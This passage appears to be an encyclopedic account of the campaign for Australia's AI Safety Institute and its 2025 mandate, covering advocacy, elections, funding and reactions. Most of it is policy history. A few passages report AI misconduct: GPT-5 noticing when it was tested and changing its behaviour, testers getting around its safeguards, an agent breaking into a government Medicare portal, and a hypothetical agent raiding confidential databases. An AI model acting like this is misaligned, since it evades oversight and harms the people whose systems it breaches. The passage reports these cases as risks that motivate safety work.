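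The charity asked for between $8 million and $50 million a year. It added two reasons that did not depend on growth: the government would need its own technical experts to oversee AI, and it had made commitments that called for them. Some of these commitments only loosely supported the request. The submission cited the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. The commission had recommended a body to monitor automated decisions in government services, but Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and a laboratory for frontier models would be poorly suited to supervising such a system.

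The forecasts of AI's value are too far apart to be much use for planning, since the highest is more than 13 times the lowest. The Tech Council's 156 per cent matches a rise from $45 billion to $115 billion, the figure McGrath and Reynolds had quoted in the Senate to argue against regulation that might slow companies down. Good Ancestors used a similar range to argue for a safety body that might speed up adoption. Because the forecasts estimate only what fast adoption is worth, they cannot show whether avoiding regulation or creating a safety body would bring it about.

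There is good evidence that Australians distrust AI. A KPMG study that Australians for AI Safety cited in May 2025 found that only a third trusted it and half had experienced or seen harm from it. It is much less clear that this distrust stops them from using it. The government's 2023 discussion paper attributed low adoption partly to a lack of trust, and the Senate committee repeated this. Yet by April 2026 the government had reported that 40 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI and that Australian consumers ranked high in using it. People can evidently use a technology that worries them. Distrust may still have slowed adoption in areas such as medicine, where mistakes do more harm, but national figures cannot show that.

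The weakest part of Good Ancestors' case is the claim that an institute would raise trust. The British institute was more than a year old by January 2025, so it was possible in principle to compare British attitudes before and after its launch. Good Ancestors relied instead on the level of public concern. Most people have probably never heard of these institutes, and a good one will sometimes publish alarming findings.

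The public also seems to have wanted more than an institute could provide. In the KPMG study, 78 per cent of Australians called for tougher government regulation.

The claim about an assurance industry is plausible but vague. Good Ancestors pointed to Australia's experience in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity, where its firms and regulators have strong reputations. An institute might help by training specialists and giving contracts to local companies. But the $276 billion forecast is global, and it doesn't show how much of the work would come to Australia or whether an institute would change that.

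Good Ancestors also calculated that its request came to between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of the yearly benefits of AI. The arithmetic is right, but Australia would presumably get most of those benefits without an institute. The ratio makes more sense as a break-even point. Even at $50 million a year and with the lowest forecast of benefits, an institute would pay for itself if it made AI about 0.1 per cent more valuable to the country. The required gain is small enough to make the proposal a reasonable bet despite the gaps in the argument, but it would be nearly impossible to tell afterwards whether the Institute had achieved it.

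The range covered very different organisations. An institute with $8 million a year could employ a few dozen people at most and would have to rely on foreign partners for much of its testing, while one with $50 million a year could run a serious research programme. The government eventually provided $29.8 million over four years, an average of about $7.5 million a year, which was slightly less than the lowest amount Good Ancestors had asked for.

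## The election campaign and the new ministers, March to November 2025

The advocates' January request to the Treasury brought no quick result. Information Age's *Labor vs Coalition tech policies to know this election* (2025) reported that the March budget's lack of AI funding had disappointed industry groups. On 24 March, the day before the budget, Australians for AI Safety launched a campaign aimed at voters in the 3 May federal election. Labor won without promising an institute, and campaigners spent the next six months pressing its new ministers for one. In November, the independent MP Kate Chaney published her own design for an institute, days before the government announced one.

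### The open letter

The campaign's open letter asked the next government for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) bases the first request mainly on the Seoul Declaration, but also cites Australia's own AI Ethics Principles, which call for AI to be transparent and reliable. Frontier models are hard to interpret and predict, and the campaign's organisers thought an institute could lead the technical work on both problems.

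The letter compared AI with aviation. It argued that strict safety regulation had helped air travel to flourish, and that Australians hesitate to use AI because the country lacks the rules and checks that would give them confidence in it. In a later survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026), 94 per cent of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial flights, which suggests that the comparison suited public opinion. The university also reported that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that of flying. This ratio is less certain than it sounds because the figure for AI comes from forecasts, while plane crashes can be counted.

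The comparison with aviation supports the Act more than the institute. Passengers trust airlines partly because a regulator can ground a plane, but the proposed institute could not have kept an unsafe model off the market. Jisoo Kim, who co-founded an AI consultancy and supported regulation, made a similar comparison with cars, saying that buyers assume a new car has passed its safety checks and don't expect to crash-test it themselves. Their confidence also depends on checks that manufacturers cannot refuse.

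The best-known signatory was Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord warned that without an institute, Australia might have little say over AI systems that would increasingly affect it. Other signatories included Richard Dazeley, who had supported the 2023 letter; Soroush Pour, who had testified alongside Greg Sadler in the Senate; and Oscar Delaney, who worked at IAPS, the think tank that had described the first wave of institutes. Paul Salmon, a professor who studies how people work with complex systems, and Terry Flew of the University of Sydney also signed.

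All the signature counts for the letter come from the campaign. *The $600 Billion Question* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025) reports more than 200 signatures by 7 April, and by mid-May the campaign was referring to "hundreds". Both counts combine experts, public figures and concerned citizens. Good Ancestors' launch post invited anyone to sign, including people overseas, though the charity especially wanted experts and people with a connection to Australia. The counts therefore don't show how many Australian AI experts wanted an institute.

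### What the parties said

Good Ancestors had spent several months preparing the campaign and had planned for a close result. Forecasts gave about a 40 per cent chance of a hung parliament, in which neither Labor nor the Coalition would have a majority. Independents and small parties could then have made their support conditional on particular policies. The organisers wanted commitments from them as well as from the major parties. They kept to two requests they thought an Australian government could realistically grant.

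A scorecard on the campaign's website showed where candidates in each electorate stood on the two requests. Voters could also use the site to email local candidates who had not given a position. On 9 April the campaign held an online town hall with a panel of researchers and businesspeople. David Shoebridge, the Greens' AI spokesperson, accepted an invitation, and the organisers also invited Ed Husic and the Coalition's Sussan Ley.

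The final results appeared three days before the vote, in Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four parties fully supported both an institute and an Act: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing party funded by the mining billionaire Clive Palmer. Senator David Pocock and other independents also supported both. The Libertarian Party generally opposed both and called them "government schemes".

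The Greens may have come to support an institute during the election. Their senators had not asked for one in their comments on the Senate inquiry, and on 7 April the campaign listed the party only as a strong supporter of an AI Act. By 30 April it listed the Greens as supporting both an Act and an institute. This could reflect a fuller answer to the questionnaire rather than a change of mind, but it put a party with seats in the Senate on record as supporting an institute.

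Neither major party took a clear position, and the scorecard gave both a question mark. The Coalition's reply attacked Labor for holding roundtables, commissioning reports and announcing advisory bodies instead of acting, but did not say whether the Coalition wanted an institute or an Act. Taylor Hawkins of the advocacy group Foundations for Tomorrow used the word "policrastination" to describe one party accusing the other of inaction while proposing nothing itself.

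The campaign later said that "tens of thousands" of Australians had used the scorecard, but did not explain how it had counted them. People who look up a candidate's position also do not necessarily vote on it. Even so, that is a respectable audience for a small charity in an election with little discussion of technology. Brookes (2025) wrote in *The silence on tech policy is setting off alarm bells* that the parties had said almost nothing on the subject in a month of campaigning.

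Labor won a clear majority in the House of Representatives, so there was no hung parliament and it did not need to bargain with independents there. It still needed other parties' votes to pass laws in the Senate, but creating an institute did not require legislation. The campaign gained public supporters but little leverage from the commitments it had collected.

There is no good evidence that Labor promised an institute before the election, although Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) described the November announcement as "fulfilling a promise made by Labor prior to the last election". Labor's position was still unclear on the scorecard three days before the vote, and Australians for AI Safety had good reason to publicise a pledge if it had obtained one. Information Age's round-up of party policies that week listed Labor's proposed guardrails,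 possible bans on dangerous systems and an AI capability plan, but no institute.

Startup Daily may have meant the Seoul summit, which came before the election. Andrew Charlton cited Seoul, not the election campaign, in the transcript published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

### Sadler's argument about allies and trade

In April, Sadler argued for an institute in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank. The article was about Australia's position between China and allies such as the United States, whereas the letter was mostly about public trust.

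Sadler thought that Australia should keep its word to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union, especially as international norms were weakening. China had also founded an AI safety institute and signalled that it wanted to work with the Western ones. The Seoul documents contained no promise of an institute, but Australia's partners might still have wanted more technical help from it. That is a better reason for founding one, and it does not depend on how anyone reads the declaration.

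Sadler wrote that the US government was deregulating its technology companies and racing China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match human thinking. Sadler concluded that American labs were therefore less likely to deal at the source with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Australia needed its own technical expertise, Sadler argued, because other countries could use its dependence on them as leverage.

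An institute's staff could check what a company or a foreign government claimed about a model, so the country would depend less on their word. But Australia would still rely on American companies for the models themselves. If those companies were becoming less careful, an institute with no power over them would be only a modest remedy, so this part of the argument again supports an Act more than an institute.

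The most practical argument was about trade. In March the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had urged President Trump to include in the two countries' trade dispute an Australian law that encourages technology platforms to pay news publishers. In the same submission, the association complained about Australia's plan to regulate high-risk AI models. Sadler still saw merit in an AI Act, but thought it might face "a rocky political path". An institute could start at once without the same risk.

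This was probably right. An institute imposes no duties on American companies, so they have little to complain about, and Microsoft had already told the Senate that it supported one. Brookes also suggested that neither side of politics was willing to provoke Trump over technology during the election. But the argument was awkward for a campaign that wanted both measures. It gave ministers who feared Washington's reaction a reason to create the institute and leave the Act for later, though they may well have reached that conclusion without Sadler.

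Sadler's suggestion that "security" might be a better name than "safety" fitted this argument, since that name might have been better received in Washington. It would have suited a narrow institute with close links to the intelligence agencies, but it fitted the campaign's other arguments less well. There is good reason to use "safety" for an institute meant to make ordinary people more confident about using AI, as aviation rules reassure passengers. "Security" would also have been too narrow for the broader body that Chaney proposed in November, which would look into biased loan decisions and chatbots' effects on mental health.

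### A letter and a white paper for the new ministers

Tim Ayres received the open letter on 14 May 2025, his first day as industry minister. Australians for AI Safety also sent it to Charlton. Treasurer Jim Chalmers wanted AI to raise productivity, so the campaign returned to the argument about trust and adoption that Good Ancestors had made to the Treasury in January. It also described Ayres's predecessor, Husic, as slow to act on both requests, which gave Ayres an easy way to compare favourably with him.

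At about the same time, Good Ancestors published a longer programme, the *Australian AI Policy White Paper*. It proposed four tasks for an institute: building expertise in Australia, assessing risks, developing tools and helping partners in the region. The charity had previously put little emphasis on regional help. Such help could have given Australia a distinct role in the International Network, since few countries in Southeast Asia or the Pacific could afford to test frontier models themselves.

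The charity also wanted the government to:

- pass an AI Act with flexible definitions of high-risk systems
- recruit leading Australian AI experts working overseas to its expert panel
- add specific guidance on advanced systems to the voluntary AI Safety Standard
- bid to host the AI summit after India's and return its agenda to safety
- invest in computing infrastructure, using Australia's clean energy.

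In the longer term, Good Ancestors hoped for a global treaty that might cap AI capabilities so that nobody built systems far beyond human intelligence. An institute was a small and uncontroversial request by comparison, and a government could agree to it without accepting the charity's views about superintelligence. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the government spent 15 months and $200,000 setting up the AI expert panel, then scrapped it in February 2026 with little explanation.

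### The case for other priorities

The Libertarian Party objected to an institute in principle, as another government scheme. Most other critics during these months argued about regulation or what the government should do first. The Coalition's complaint about advisory bodies could also have applied to an institute, since its main role would be to advise.

The most influential objection came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In August 2025 it recommended that the government pause work on mandatory guardrails and pass AI-specific laws only as a last resort, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. It preferred to close the gaps that AI had exposed in existing laws. The commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and Commissioner Stephen King warned that new economy-wide rules could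 leave Australia behind. Chalmers welcomed the report and promised a "middle course".

The commission's argument weakened the case for the proposed Act much more than the case for an institute. Existing regulators handling AI under existing laws would need someone to explain the technology to them and spot the gaps, which an institute could do. Fraser wrote that the guardrails process had already "evaporated" when Ayres replaced Husic, and the government later dropped the idea of an Act. Trade unions wanted a standalone AI Act and protection for workers who might lose their jobs to AI.

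In September the Gradient Institute (2025) replied that the commission's approach could work for conventional technologies, including some kinds of AI, but not for advanced systems that have many uses and develop unpredictably. A law can address a known gap, but the developers of a frontier model may not know what it can do until they have built it. This is a good reason to have experts who follow the models closely, but it does not settle whether those experts should have legal powers.

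### GPT-5 and the cyber security submission

On 8 August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Good Ancestors argued that the launch showed Australia was unprepared. Its statement appeared in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit* (2025). The charity pointed to OpenAI's warning that the model might help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Britain's institute had found several ways around the model's safeguards, including one that got past every layer. Sadler accused the government of having "its head in the sand" because Australia had no institute with experts examining such risks.

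The example also supports the case against an Australian institute. British testers had found the weakness, and OpenAI was fixing it for users everywhere, so Australians benefited without paying for an institute. The charity Good Ancestors answered this objection three weeks later in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, which was planning the next stage of the national cyber security strategy. The charity argued that relying on foreign institutes and AI companies limited Australia's ability to assess threats and respond to them. That argument is convincing for local matters, such as how an AI agent might attack an Australian government system, but less convincing for general tests of a model that is the same in every country.

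Outside researchers found that GPT-5 often detected when someone was testing it and could change its behaviour. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland compared this to a job interview, in which a polished answer does not show what a candidate will do at work. If models behave better when tested, an institute's results are less reliable. This is also a reason to fund research into better tests, which Good Ancestors also wanted.

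For the cyber security submission, Good Ancestors drew on its own survey of 64 experts in AI, security, law and public policy, who assessed five threats. More than 93 per cent considered the government's measures against loss of control inadequate. Only 18 per cent thought loss of control would probably cause moderate or greater harm in Australia within five years, where moderate harm could mean as little as $20 million in damage. But 54 per cent expected loss of control to cause catastrophic harm if it happened, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion in damage. The sample was small and the survey was part of the charity's policy work, so the percentages are a rough guide to the views of some informed people.

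Another of the five threats was an AI agent that competently pursues a goal its user did not intend. The charity gave the example of an agent that is asked for market research and breaks into confidential databases to get it. The OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal ten months later.

Good Ancestors wanted a technical institute with no regulatory role. It also wanted the government to place the institute within its existing cyber security arrangements and link it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend the country's networks. Such an institute would have been closer to the security body Sadler had described in April than to the Institute the government created in the industry department.

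### Kate Chaney's design for an institute

Chaney publicly proposed an institute on 21 November 2025, four days before the government announced one. Her discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*, followed several months of talks with AI developers, policy experts, academics and advocacy groups. In the same month, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) recommended an institute in a report with the consulting firm Kearney (ATSE, *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity*, 2025). Neither proposal is likely to have prompted the decision, because ministers seldom agree on a new body in a few days.

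Chaney proposed three functions for the institute. It would identify and monitor risks, work with other countries' institutes and with AI developers, and give technical support to Australian regulators and policymakers. For example, if the competition regulator was investigating an AI shopping app that might mislead consumers, the institute could test how the app behaved in different situations. The regulator would then decide what to do. Chaney did not want the institute to have regulatory powers.

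The first function she proposed was much broader than the campaign's usual focus on frontier AI. Chaney wrote that institutes overseas tended to concentrate on unlikely catastrophes, while most current harm came from the widespread use of existing tools. She argued that an Australian institute should address both. It would test whether a new OpenAI model could help create chemical weapons, but also monitor whether chatbots were contributing to suicides and how police were using AI. It would also investigate individual cases of harm, such as a government system that miscalculated people's debts.

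This broad scope made the institute easier to justify to voters, who are more likely to encounter a harmful chatbot than a chemical weapon. It would also have made the institute expensive, because testing models for dangerous knowledge and studying how people use them require different staff. Investigations would have been the hardest part, because an investigator looking into a suicide would probably need the user's conversations, and an institute without legal powers could only ask the company for them.

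Chaney insisted that the institute be independent and well resourced. She called the British institute, which she said received £66 million a year, the "gold standard" for resources. She did not name a sum for Australia, although she called for more funding in 2026. She said the institute should not promote AI adoption, which was the National AI Centre's job, and told the ABC (2025) that it should give regulators "frank and fearless advice". But she did not say whether an independent institute should have its own statute and board or could sit inside a department. A separate statutory body would be harder for a minister to influence, but Parliament would have to pass a law to create it, and Chaney wanted an institute urgently.

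Chaney wrote in her paper that every country in the International Network except Australia and Kenya had an institute. Good Ancestors had made the same comparison in its August submission. It is more accurate than the earlier claim that Australia was the only Seoul signatory without an institute, but Chaney's table lists 14 network members, including Germany, India, Israel and Brazil, while the British institute lists only ten.

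The ABC's interviewer asked Chaney about the Productivity Commission's preference for less regulation. She replied that rules and productivity were "two sides of the same coin", because people would use AI more widely if they felt safe. This was the campaign's usual answer, although her own paper reported that 49 per cent of Australian employees were already using AI at work. The answer also concerned regulation, but the institute she was proposing would not regulate anyone. Her better argument, which holds whether or not Australia passes new laws, was that AI moves fast, government moves slowly, and public servants lacked the technical skills to keep up.

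## The announcement of November 2025 and the Institute's mandate

Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton announced the Institute at a press conference in Canberra on 25 November 2025. A week later the government published its National AI Plan, which described the Institute's work and confirmed that no Australian AI Act would accompany the Institute. Advocates had asked for both an institute and an Act. The Institute can test AI models and advise people who hold legal powers, but it has no legal powers of its own.

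### What the ministers said

Ayres told reporters that the government would fund an institute inside the industry department and have it running early in 2026. Its staff would test and monitor AI models and platforms, advise ministers on gaps in the law and in the government's skills, and work with researchers and with similar institutes overseas. Charlton said the staff would "scan the horizon" for new risks and then help departments and agencies reduce them. When asked about the budget, Ayres deferred the figure to MYEFO.

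Charlton presented the decision as fulfilling a promise made in Seoul. Officials had been more cautious the day before in a briefing for ministers, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). They wrote that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's "commitment to collaborate with international partners", and cited the Seoul Declaration alongside the Bletchley Declaration and a later statement from Paris. Their wording is close to what Australia had signed. The released text mentions no promise to found an institute, although officials may have suggested Charlton's stronger version in the parts of the briefing that the Department blacked out.

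The briefing also helps to date the decision. On 20 and 21 November, officials supplied a draft media release, talking points and a list of interested organisations at the minister's request. Kate Chaney published her proposal on 21 November, by which time ministers were already preparing their announcement. The announcement came during National AI Week, on the day of an Australian Industry Group event about AI at the National Press Club.

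### The mandate in the National AI Plan

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the mandate in the Plan's chapter on safety, published on 2 December. The Institute covers upstream risks and downstream harms. Upstream risks come from how developers build and train a model and from what it can do, such as writing working malware. Downstream harms are the effects on people when someone uses an AI system, such as a recruitment tool wrongly rejecting older applicants. This broad remit is closer to Chaney's design than to the frontier laboratory most campaigners had in mind.

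| Function | What the Institute can do | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Follow new models, and reports of harm from AI in use | Companies to report incidents or hand over data about their users |
| Testing | Test any model it can get access to, alone or with technical partners | A developer to provide an unreleased model, or to fix or withdraw one that does badly |
| Sharing information | Brief ministers, agencies and regulators, and publish research | Anyone to act on the findings |
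| Supporting regulators | Give technical advice, collect reports of gaps in the law and track what regulators do about a risk | A regulator to investigate or penalise a company |
| International work | Join tests and research with other countries' institutes | A foreign institute to share its results, or a foreign company to cooperate |

The limits in the last column follow from the Institute's legal position. It is a branch of the Technology and Digital Policy Division in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In a February 2026 briefing, the department told Charlton that the Institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers".

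For testing, this matters most before a model is released. After release, the Institute's staff can usually examine the public version as any customer could, but by then people who want to misuse the model also have access to it.

The Institute's main audience is the government. According to the February briefing, it will not advise the public, and it will pass on its findings to businesses and everyone else mainly through the National AI Centre. Officials chose the centre because it already had the contacts. So although a separate institute does the safety work, as Greg Sadler had urged, an organisation that promotes AI still decides how to explain most of the results to industry. The Plan partly guards against this by committing the Institute to publish safety research.

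The Institute's strongest tool for dealing with regulators may be tracking how they respond to risks. Officials wrote that it would follow how agencies and regulators carried out measures against a risk, and help ensure that nobody overlooked a risk. A regulator that ignored a warning would not break any rule, but might have to explain itself to a minister.

The Plan also leaves some of the gravest risks largely to other government bodies. The Department of Home Affairs leads policy on AI and national security, and works with intelligence and police agencies on the most serious threats. The safety chapter mentions artificial general intelligence only once, as a future threat that national security agencies will address with foreign partners. The Institute has contact with those agencies, and one of its teams deals with the intelligence community. But a campaigner worried mainly about people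 losing control of AI would have found little about that risk in the Institute's published mandate.

### Would the Institute make companies obey the law?

In their media release, the ministers, Ayres and Charlton, wrote that the government would give the Institute "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which, read literally, describes a regulator. Under the Plan released a week later, the Institute would "support existing regulators with independent advice" towards the same goal, leaving those regulators responsible for securing compliance.

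Some readers had taken the first version literally. The technology news site techpartner.news ran the headline *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* (Pollock, 2025), and Information Age reported that the Institute would ensure companies complied with Australian laws. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, went further in *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), praising the government's commitment to a body with "the capability to hold developers accountable".

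The government probably didn't change its mind during that week. Officials had attached an outline of the Institute to their 24 November briefing, and its stated objective was to monitor, test and help share information, with no mention of enforcement. In the same media release, Charlton described the Institute as working with regulators. Careless drafting is the likelier explanation, and it led unions to welcome a power that the Institute was never going to have. The Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) shows that, after the Plan came out, the ACTU still expected the Institute to help hold technology companies accountable. As an adviser, the Institute can help with that only if a regulator takes up the case.

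### How a fraud risk would move through the system

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton in February 2026 that the Institute would have four teams. All four would be involved if, for example, an overseas company released a model that could hold a telephone conversation in a voice copied from a short recording, and banks soon reported that customers had sent money to callers who sounded exactly like their daughters.

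1. The Emerging AI Risks team notices the problem. It tracks both new model capabilities, such as the copied voice, and harms, such as the banks' reports.
2. The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests the model. It might try to set up a hundred scam calls, count how many the model agrees to make and see how easily a user can get around its refusals. Australia has helped the International Network test AI agents for fraud, so the team would have methods to draw on. The developer could share its own test results, but may decline.
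3. The AI Regulatory Engagement team works out who needs the findings, in this case the police and the financial and consumer regulators. The AI Risk Advisory team suggests remedies. It might advise that banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.
4. The regulators and police decide what to do. A financial regulator can press the banks to improve their checks, and police can pursue the callers. The developer is a harder target because it has not defrauded anyone. A regulator would have to find an existing legal duty that the company had breached.
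5. If no such duty exists, the regulator reports the gap to the Institute, which advises the responsible minister. The minister can propose a new law, and Parliament has to pass it.

Meanwhile the National AI Centre could warn small businesses about the calls, and the Institute would keep track of what each agency had done.

The arrangement suits cases in which a regulator already has power over someone who can stop the harm, as it does here over the banks. It works less well if only the developer can fix the problem. The Institute cannot order the developer to change the model, and a regulator can do so only if an existing law allows it. New legislation could take a year or more, while a model like this one might reach millions of users in weeks.

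### The guardrails and the AI Act

The government had earlier proposed rules that would have applied before such a model caused harm. In 2024, under Ed Husic, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published ten proposed guardrails for high-risk AI, along with a draft definition of "high-risk". The guardrails would have required developers and deployers to take specific steps at each stage of a system's life.

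*Taking responsibility*, by the law firm MinterEllison, describes three ways the government considered to make the guardrails binding. The government could write them into existing laws, sector by sector. It could pass a framework law with common definitions and amend other laws to match. Or it could pass a single AI law for the whole economy and create an independent regulator to enforce it. The last option was closest to the Australian AI Act that campaigners wanted.

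The government adopted none of them. More than 300 people and organisations had responded to the consultation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and industry respondents stressed that the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation. The government said it would not proceed "at this time", which left it free to return to binding standards, as it did the following July. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, the law scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a "major reversal".

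Ayres argued against a catch-all AI law in his *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute* on the day the Plan was released. He said that AI was changing daily and that a "set and forget" approach might not keep Australians safe. He also said that existing laws on privacy, consumer rights and workplace safety already applied to AI, and that a catch-all law risked "doubling up on rules" and making agencies less effective and less accountable. Charlton had made the point about the pace of change more forcefully in November, when he said that any rules written then would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or twelve months.

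The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds. The government was relying on laws that Parliament had mostly passed before ChatGPT was released, and it defended them as technology-neutral, meaning they regulate conduct whatever tool a person uses. If those laws can last, so could an AI Act written the same way. A duty to test a product and manage its risks probably won't date quickly, though a rule about one type of model may.

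The argument about overlap is better. A bank that uses AI to assess loans already answers to financial regulators and must obey discrimination law, so a second set of duties could make it unclear who was in charge. The Treasury had also reviewed consumer law and found that people who buy AI products have the same protections as other customers, with only minor points to clarify. But overlap is not much of a problem for frontier model developers, because few existing rules deal with how they build and test their models.

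Neither argument explains why the government dropped the guardrails themselves, because it could have written them into existing laws. That was the first of its own three options, and it would have avoided a catch-all Act and left each regulator in charge of its sector. Industry's objections and the Productivity Commission's advice to pause the guardrails explain the decision better. Australia had also just agreed to develop a technology deal with the United States, which may have made ministers wary of rules aimed mainly at American companies, although they did not give this as a reason.

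Some academics agreed with the government. In the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of expert comments, the engineer Javaan Chahl argued that it is almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought it sensible to look for gaps in existing laws first because people use AI in so many ways.

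Critics replied that the existing laws were already failing. Digital Rights Watch, a charity that campaigns on privacy and online freedoms, pointed to biased medical systems, chatbots that encourage suicide and fake sexual images of real people. In the charity's *Media Release* (2025), its policy head, Tom Sulston, described risk-management plans, testing and transparency as "basic demands of any technology company". The charity wanted regulators with the money and powers to step in before serious harm occurred. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney told the Science Media Centre that existing laws had not stopped digital platforms from taking much of the news media's revenue, so it was unclear how they would cope with a larger disruption.

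*Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks*, a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, the think tank that had hosted Ayres, called the approach a "structural gamble". Its main objection was that some risks cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security at once, while each regulator is responsible for only one part. The government could fairly answer that it had created the Institute partly to coordinate their work. That would help regulators share information, but it would not solve the problem if none of them had the power to act on it.

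An Act had little political support left. Alex Hawke, the Coalition's industry spokesman, wrote in *Tim Ayres' early Christmas present for the unions* that the Plan "sensibly avoids" one. Both major parties were opposed, so the Greens and independents who had backed an Act during the election could not pass one.

### The advisory body

The government also dropped its plan for a permanent AI advisory panel of outside experts, which was to give ministers independent advice from universities, industry and community groups. The 2024 budget had set aside $21.6 million for the panel and the National AI Centre together. *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (Startup Daily, 2025) reports that the Department confirmed in December 2025, in answer to a senator's question, that the appointments would not go ahead. A spokesperson for Ayres said a more dynamic approach had "superseded" the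 proposal. Fraser's date for the decision, February 2026, is therefore too late.

Ministers had abandoned the panel by August 2025. Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* draws on documents that the Senate ordered the government to release. By February 2025 officials had chosen 12 nominees from 275 applicants, and Husic had asked the nominees for paperwork. The nominees then heard nothing for six months. In August an official asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the panel would not proceed, and an adviser agreed to telling the 12 nominees but not the others. Officials received talking points that cited the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI".

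The government presented the Institute as the panel's replacement, though it had dropped the panel about three months before announcing the Institute. The Institute may still have been planned as a replacement, since Ayres said in November that planning had taken several months. The panel would have given outsiders a permanent place from which to tell ministers they were wrong. The Institute is a poor substitute for that independent criticism, because its staff are public servants who answer to those ministers, and it consults unions, businesses and researchers only when it chooses to. It can, however, test models, which a panel of part-time advisers could not have done.

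Hawke complained in *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI* (2025) that the decision had left businesses "voiceless". During the election campaign, the Coalition had mocked Labor for announcing advisory bodies instead of acting. Senator David Pocock, whose record on the subject was more consistent, urged ministers to listen to independent researchers and community groups, and accused the government of "basically giving us industry lines".

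### Who welcomed the Institute, and on what conditions

Almost everyone who commented on 25 November welcomed the Institute, partly because they expected different things from it. Campaigners saw it as the first of two measures, while business groups saw it as a reason the second was unnecessary.

Australians for AI Safety called the announcement a "great start" and said it would keep pressing for regulation of high-risk AI. Michael Noetel, one of its experts, thought the choice of leader was among the most important decisions. He wanted someone who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley, because the Institute would have to negotiate with companies for access. Alexander Saeri, another of its experts, wanted the Institute to have enough money to hire sought-after specialists and pay for computing power, and a mission centred on severe or catastrophic risks.

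The government met Saeri's last condition only in part. A week later the Plan made the Institute responsible for downstream harms as well, so its staff would have to divide their time. Later official descriptions shifted back towards frontier AI. In April 2026 the Australian Government listed testing frontier models first among the Institute's activities. Ayres announced $29.9 million for the Institute, slightly more than MYEFO later provided.

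The campaign also offered new evidence that an institute would raise public trust, the weakest step in Good Ancestors' case to the Treasury. In a University of Queensland survey led by Noetel, 90 per cent of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks. This is more relevant than general figures about public concern, but respondents were predicting their reaction to a body that did not yet exist, and it is easy to say yes to such a question.

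The UTS Human Technology Institute cared more about harms people were already experiencing. Its co-director Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, mentioned scams, deepfakes and the Robodebt scandal, and wanted the AI Safety Institute to supply expertise to regulators and to agencies introducing AI. Nicholas Davis, the other co-director, asked that the new institute draw on the experience of people most at risk from faulty systems and stay "independent from vested interests". Davis also hoped it would give companies practical guidance, a task officials later assigned mainly to the National AI Centre.

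The Institute can probably stay more independent of companies than of the government. Its staff are public servants, bound by the usual rules on conflicts of interest, but it is part of a department that also promotes the AI industry.

Industry groups representing large companies welcomed the Institute. The Business Council of Australia's *National AI Plan an important step forward* lists the Institute and the absence of a standalone AI Act among the measures the council had sought. Its chief executive, Bran Black, said the Institute could support safe adoption "without heavy-handed or duplicative regulation". But the council wanted the government to check existing protections for gaps before proposing any new rules on AI at work. DIGI, an industry association whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, also welcomed the Institute, according to Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National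 AI Plan mixed*.

The engineering academy ATSE wanted investment as well as safety, and called for regional computing centres, a supply of trained specialists and AI training for the whole population. Sue Keay, who directs the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought the Plan listed the right things but committed no real money to them.

Unions wanted nearly the opposite of what the Business Council wanted. The ACTU hoped the Institute would scrutinise models built overseas and make developers fully disclose how their products worked and what safeguards they had. It also wanted workers to share in the gains from AI. The Independent Education Union, which represents staff in non-government schools, said in *New AI Safety Institute will help make workplaces and schools safer* that the government had developed the Institute in consultation with unions.

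The sharpest criticism came after the Plan made clear that no new law would follow. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group that had called for an institute, accused the government of putting AI adoption ahead of people's safety and rights, and asked for a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. David Shoebridge of the Greens called the Institute a "toothless tiger".

Simon Kriss, chief executive of Sovereign Australia AI, used the same phrase but approved of the decision not to regulate broadly. Kriss worried that the Institute would be ineffective if Australia bought all its AI from overseas companies that cared less about its laws. Kriss was promoting locally built models and had a business interest in saying so, but the concern is sound. The companies whose models the Institute most needs to test are foreign, and under the Plan they could decide how much to show the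 Institute.

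## Budget, staff and leadership, December 2025 to May 2026

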